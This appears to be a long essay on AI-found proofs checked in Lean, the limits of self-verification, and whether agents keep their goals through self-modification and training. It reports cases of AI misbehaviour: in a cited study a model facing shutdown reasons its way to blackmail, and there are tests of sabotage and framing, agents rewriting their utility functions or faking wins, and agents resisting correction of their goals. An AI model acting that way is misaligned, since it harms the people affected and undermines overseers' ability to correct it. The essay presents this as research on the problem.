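On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine all products that take one number from each row and column. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts some of them.

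Those signs make the determinant far easier to calculate. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but a standard method finds the determinant in a few thousand steps by combining rows. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps for an n × n table, or about a million when n is 20.

Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent of an n×n matrix in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains how this became a statement about two classes of polynomials. VP contains the polynomials that can be calculated efficiently with additions and multiplications. VNP contains sums of possibly exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is among the hardest of these. If the permanent is not in VP, the two classes differ.

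Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent requires at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3) steps. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n, but not by much. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, it overtakes n³ only when n passes 2²⁷, about 134 million. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so its bound is slightly weaker.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a research model of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026), OpenAI's version came less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean.

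Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that both proofs end with a diagonal argument, like Cantor's and Turing's. The technique has now helped settle a famous question that is not about self-referential proofs or programs. This gives Demski's view some support, since a method from logic proved useful elsewhere. But the method was already in textbooks, where an AI system could learn it without practising on logical puzzles.

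### What stood in the way

Neither proof required Lean to establish that Lean's own proofs are true. People who accept that VP ≠ VNP because Lean checked it have to trust Lean's proofs themselves. In practice, finding a proof was the hard part. 新智元 cites a 1956 letter from Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find proofs of length n in about n or n² steps, it could completely replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Although Gödel had himself shown that some statements have no proof, he thought the decisive question was how long the search would take. That question developed into P versus NP, which remains open.

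Most difficulties in formal work are of other kinds. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes several in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. One is that the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless version that also allows 0 is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof.

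Some statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even include a statement of the main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

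Proof checking also has physical limits. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. When Buzzard tried to check the result, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

A correct formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is harder, in the worst case, than the halting problem. They object to treating a successful check in Lean as a check of the written argument. If the formal statement is right, the theorem holds even if the two proofs differ, but readers may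 lose an explanation they can rely on.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026), a theoretical paper, does argue that logic itself will limit progress. It considers a series of AI systems, each able to solve every task that the one before it could. The share of tasks solved must then rise by less and less in the long run. The paper adds that, by the theorems of Löb and others, some logical tasks will always remain unsolved. The first conclusion holds for any share that keeps rising but can't exceed 100 per cent, and it doesn't show whether the share levels off at 60 per cent or at 99.9. The second doesn't show whether anyone would ever need to solve the remaining tasks. The record of 2026 suggests that such tasks are rare among the problems mathematicians care about, but even a rare task, such as "prove that your own proofs are sound",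 could matter to a self-modifying agent.

### AI work on logic itself

Writing a formal proof does not require an interest in what formal theories can prove. Claude could prove 29,500 lemmas about number theory without considering whether Lean is consistent. There are few clear examples of AI work on metamathematics, at least compared with the hundreds of results in other fields.

The consistency proof for con-leche is the best example. Another is *HOL in HOL over a set-theoretic universe*, in which Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) used the checker Isabelle to prove that a version of higher-order logic is consistent. Their logic includes an axiom of infinity, which no finite model can satisfy, so they built an infinite model and had to assume a theory about as strong as standard set theory. Claude drafted parts of the work under continuous human direction. Breitner also mentions rumours that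 AI has finished the missing theory for Lean4Lean, but nobody has published it.

Both published results use a stronger theory to justify a weaker one, as Harrison did in 2006. Neither is about provability logic or the Löbian obstacle. Some of OpenAI's 722 papers may also be about logic, so these examples can't show how common such work is. People are still producing new results of this kind. In September 2026, *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro 2026) gave a formal proof that a small part of Lean's type theory, with no axiom of choice, is enough to prove that the set theory ZF is consistent. One would naturally have expected this part to be too weak.

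We also can't infer an AI system's interests from what it has proved, because people choose most of the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and then set an internal model to work on the remaining ones, with roughly 10,000 agents. An Anthropic researcher wanted to know whether Claude could make progress on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. Breitner asked for a verified checker because he was worried about bugs. If nobody asks for a theorem in provability logic, the lack of one is weak evidence that a capable system would have no use for it.

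People asked because AI systems were producing proofs that hardly anyone could read. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for much of her career. She said it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Such readers depend on a checker, and the more they depend on it, the more they gain from a proof that the checker is sound.

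An AI system that ran its own research would have the same reason to study its checker, especially if other systems kept sending it proofs. This seems a better argument for expecting capable reasoners to study metamathematics than the number of theorems they have proved so far. But once a good verified checker exists, a reasoner can use it without studying the theory behind it, as most mathematicians do. So we should expect that somebody will need to understand the theory, but not necessarily every capable reasoner.

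### Agents with nothing to do

One way to learn what a system tends to do when people don't choose its problems is to give it no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried this with six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Szeider told each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The agent worked in cycles, and its last output in each cycle became a private note that it read at the start of the next. It could save memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave brief replies, but it could not run code. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in all.

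Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, including all six with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, the agent ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature. So 11 of the 18 agents mainly studied themselves, which could be read as evidence that capable systems are drawn to self-reference.

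One agent based on Google's Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it began by rereading its description of itself. It concluded that it couldn't predict its behaviour in such detail and planned to predict broader categories of action. This is a simple experiment on self-prediction, but it involves no mathematics.

An Opus agent came closer to the subject. It started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its planks are replaced, and eventually reached Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it used as a metaphor for its own situation. When the operator questioned the connection, the agent admitted to a "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections", dropped the theorems and moved on to theories of consciousness.

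In the most mathematical run that Szeider describes, an o3 agent studied algorithms modelled on ants, which find short routes by following one another's scent trails. It invented a "negative" scent to mark bad routes, worked out when the resulting system would be stable, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four bugs in the program by reasoning through it. None of this work was about the agent itself. In these runs, interest in mathematics and interest in oneself appeared separately, although the study of provability needs both.

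Other observations suggest that language models with no task tend to talk about themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that when two copies of the model talked freely, they nearly always turned to consciousness or their own existence. Such talk is poor evidence of what the systems are like. Szeider had each model rate from 1 to 10 how much experience the agents in the 18 records seemed to have, and the same record could get anything from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

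Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data. People have written a great deal of fiction and philosophy about machines that wonder what they are, and much less about machines that study proof theory. The instructions also made these patterns more likely, because they described the agent's cycles, memory and lack of a task, which gave it little to think about except itself. The operator's replies influenced some runs too, as the Opus example shows. The settings allowed little randomness, which may partly explain why several models behaved alike in all three runs. However, xAI's Grok 4 showed all three patterns with the most restrictive setting.

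All six models date from 2025 and are far weaker than those that proved VP ≠ VNP. The experiment also doesn't test Demski's argument directly, because that argument concerns agents with goals, and Szeider's agents had none. They also had no way to check a proof or run a program. A fairer test would give an agent a distant goal and a proof checker, and let it decide how to prepare.

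## Whether trust in one's own reasoning keeps goals stable

An agent can reason flawlessly and have good grounds for trusting every successor it builds, yet still do something its designers never wanted. Suppose they put an agent in charge of a reservoir above a town. They want it to keep the town safe and supplied with water, but they give it the goal "the dam never bursts". The agent proves that an empty reservoir can't burst its dam, so it drains the reservoir and keeps it empty, and the town runs out of water. The agent's proofs are all sound and its goal has never changed, and any successor it approves will also keep the reservoir empty.

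An agent's reasoning can get worse even if its goal stays the same. Suppose the designers of an agent that runs a dam write its goal correctly, and the goal remains unchanged through a hundred upgrades. One of those upgrades speeds up the agent's flood forecasts by leaving out melting snow. In spring, the agent keeps the gates closed to save water for the summer, and the dam bursts.

Reliable reasoning, grounds for trusting a successor, and *goal stability* (the persistence of an agent's goals through learning and self-modification) are therefore separate. They are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model combines them. The parent must prove that its successor's actions will lead to G, so it would reject a successor that had a different goal as well as one that reasoned badly.

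### Why an agent would protect its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracted them. Goal-seeking systems would tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. He also expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification.

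Suppose an agent wants as many trees as possible and expects to plant 1,000 a year. It could turn itself into an agent that wants walls, but it would then build excellent walls and plant no trees. It has to decide before the change, while it still values only trees, so it would see the change as a loss of 1,000 trees a year and give the walls no value.

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal, that it foresees that a new goal would change its behaviour, and that any change of goal is its own choice. It also assumes that the goal affects the world only through what the agent does, which isn't always so. If an agent wants to preserve trees and other people can inspect its goal, someone might threaten to burn its forest unless it pays. An agent that visibly cared more about never giving in than about trees would be a poor target, so changing the goal could leave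 more trees standing. Omohundro accepted that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

Bill Hibbard proved a version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain by its present utility function. It never modifies itself, because it already acts optimally by that function. Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, which can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful by the present one.

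### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In one of their models, the agent chooses an action in the world and its next utility function, uₜ₊₁, at each step t. A utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 to what has happened in the world so far, ignoring any changes the agent has made to itself. Later scores count for less, by a factor of γ per step.

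Let xₜ be everything that has happened in the world by the end of step t. The agents differ in how they value the future:

- **Hedonistic.** The agent maximises the expected value of uₜ₊₁(xₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(xₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(xₜ₊₂) + …. It scores each outcome by the utility function it will have afterwards.
- **Ignorant.** The agent maximises the expected value of uₜ(xₜ) + γuₜ(xₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(xₜ₊₂) + …. It uses its present utility function throughout, but its forecast assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
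- **Realistic.** The agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but its forecast takes into account how it will actually choose after any change.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent plays two games, does not discount future utility, and wins 80 per cent of the time if it tries. The command works only during the first game, which the agent plays properly whether or not it uses the command. After the change, every result scores 1, so the agent has no reason to play well. Suppose it then resigns the second game.

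| Way of valuing the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Change |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent scores even the first game by its new function. The ignorant agent expects to keep trying to win, so it thinks the command makes no difference. Only the realistic agent sees that the command would make it stop trying to win the second game.

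The general theorems follow the same pattern. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the utility function that always returns 1 is optimal in every situation. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it acts just as well when judged by the original utility function.

The proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would act badly after some observation. Every observation has a nonzero probability in the model, so this successor has a lower expected value than the original way of choosing. An agent that acts optimally won't pick it, and the same argument applies to the next version.

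Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, because his agent doesn't modify itself when changing and staying the same are tied. In the chess example, only that rule would stop an ignorant agent from typing the command. A realistic agent doesn't need the rule and can still make harmless changes, such as doing the same calculations faster.

Self-reference limits what these agents can choose. In a second model, they pick their next policy directly, and a policy must specify which policy to adopt next after every history. There are too many such policies for each to be available as a choice, by an argument like Cantor's. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose only among policies that have names, such as computer programs, and show that one can assume an optimal policy is among them.

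### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do. Suppose the chess program also accepts the command "mode 3", but the agent doesn't know that this command rewrites its utility function. The agent may then try the command even if it values the future realistically. Everitt and colleagues consider having agents learn such consequences an important next step.

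This assumption also removes the hardest part of trusting a successor. A realistic agent has to work out what its successor would do, but the Vingean principle requires it to trust the successor without predicting its actions in detail. Omohundro's argument concerns why an agent would want to preserve its goal, while the Löbian obstacle concerns whether it is able to do so.

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard suggests a way to judge a stronger successor without predicting its actions. His agent learns from its own record how its results have depended on its computing resources. He cites research on chess programs, whose ratings rise in a roughly predictable way as they search further ahead. An agent could use such a pattern to estimate how well an improved version would play. But those programs were all trying to win, so the pattern would not help an agent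 detect that a new version had a different goal.

Hibbard also argues that an agent could avoid Löb's theorem by not using Peano arithmetic. The universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so the agent needs to reason about only finitely many possible objects. In principle, a program could settle every question about them by checking cases. In practice, there would be too many cases to check, since even a machine with 400 on–off switches has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible states. The agent would need shortcuts and a reason to trust them. Hibbard considers inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed more serious problems than logic.

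### When protecting the goal does harm

An agent that protects its goal is harder to repair if the goal is wrong. The agent that empties the reservoir to keep the dam from bursting would resist having "and keep the town supplied" added to its goal, because a full reservoir could burst the dam. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents.

They describe a similar problem with agents that learn their goals. If an agent learns by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, it has a reason to stop learning and keep its current one. Designers might avoid this by giving the agent a single fixed goal, such as "do what the townspeople turn out to want", because learning what the townspeople want would then serve the goal instead of replacing it. A realistic agent may also remove a built-in habit of trying new actions if experiments lower its expected utility,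 and would then lose a way to discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

A stable goal does not prevent cheating either. A chess agent rewarded for reported wins could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report a win every time. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because the agent changes its observations rather than its utility function.

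The tiling theorems for updateless agents give an agent a reason to keep its decision procedure as well as its goal. But they too take the utility function as given, so they don't show whether it was the right one or whether its terms will keep their meaning as the agent learns.

### When the agent's concepts change

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep as many fish in a bay as it can. Its first model of the bay groups animals by shape and habitat, so the agent counts dolphins as fish and protects them. It later learns a better model that groups animals by descent and predicts their breeding more accurately. Dolphins no longer count as fish, and they eat fish, so the agent now has a reason to drive them out.

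The agent has not edited its goal, and its reasoning has improved. Whether the goal has changed depends on whether the designers cared about fish in the biologist's sense or about the animals they had in mind, and the word "fish" could mean either.

This can't happen in Everitt and colleagues' model, where utility functions score sequences of actions and observations directly. Hibbard explains why designers might define utility differently. They know what they want in terms of things in the world, but a complex agent has to learn its own model of that world, so it is natural to define utility by a procedure that looks for those things in the learned model. This also helps prevent the agent from satisfying its goal with false observations. But the goal then depends on a model that is only approximate, and Hibbard acknowledges that this can make the agent act against its designers' intentions.

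An agent that expected the reclassification could protect its old goal by continuing to count fish and dolphins together. This works as long as the agent can still identify the old group using its new model, which isn't always possible. For example, many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. An agent built to store as much caloric as possible would learn from modern physics that caloric doesn't exist. If it then scored every plan at zero, its goal would not help it choose a substitute.

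Self-trust doesn't solve this problem. A logical inductor trusts its later probabilities for sentences of arithmetic, whose meaning doesn't change. If the agent in the bay trusted its later count of "fish" in the same way, it would be relying on the answer to a different question, because "fish" would have changed meaning. To keep its goal, it would need a way to translate between its old and new concepts, and neither Löb's theorem nor the ways around it provides one.

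### Models whose goals nobody wrote down

Language models such as Claude have no written utility function. Developers train them with examples and rewards, and have to infer the models' aims largely from their behavior. During training, another program changes the model's parameters, so the model doesn't choose its own changes the way Omohundro's agents do. Whether its aims persist depends mostly on the training.

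Something like Omohundro's argument does appear in the models' reasoning, however. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional test in which a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. In one example, the model reasons that it could no longer serve its goal if it were shut down, and decides on blackmail. After further training, a model in the same situation accepts that the new leadership may set different priorities, and complies. If these stated reasons reflect what drives the behaviour, the training counteracted the tendency Omohundro described.

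Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier models misbehaved because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When such a model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from older text about how AIs behave, including science fiction. On this account, the model's training had never determined what it should aim at in such situations, so its misbehavior did not involve abandoning a goal.

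Researchers tried several ways to make Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave less often in three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

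Training on a much smaller set of examples, quite unlike the tests, worked just as well as training on near-copies of them. In these examples, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Only the smaller set also improved the model's behaviour on a broader assessment. This suggests that a model can learn to pass a particular test without acquiring an aim that guides it elsewhere, and that learning the reasons for good behaviour helps.

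The closest evidence on goal stability comes from a study of further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained some versions of a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When these versions and an ordinary one then went through reinforcement learning, the versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

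OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder case involving three versions of a model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the versions still differed as expected. On more realistic conversations, the first two mostly scored alike, and when the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

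The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different documents and different later training, and either difference could explain why the effect lasted in one and faded in the other. OpenAI used fictional scenarios in which an AI picks the good or the bad action, while Anthropic's documents described a whole character and its principles. Together, the studies give no reason to expect a trained model's aims to survive every kind of later training, but they give some reason to think developers can make those aims more durable.

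Lindsey gave a more cautious view from Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who had found some methods that worked better than most. They had also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If a model's conduct depends on its name, it may not have a single goal whose persistence can be measured.

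Checking for such a goal is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it writes may reveal less of what it is doing. His team is working on ways to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. This could show why a goal had changed, provided researchers could recognise the goal.

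Models already help shape the aims of other models. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, Claude wrote the advice examples and then rewrote the answers to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove. They could make that choice because they had tested both models and had a written standard that neither model had set.
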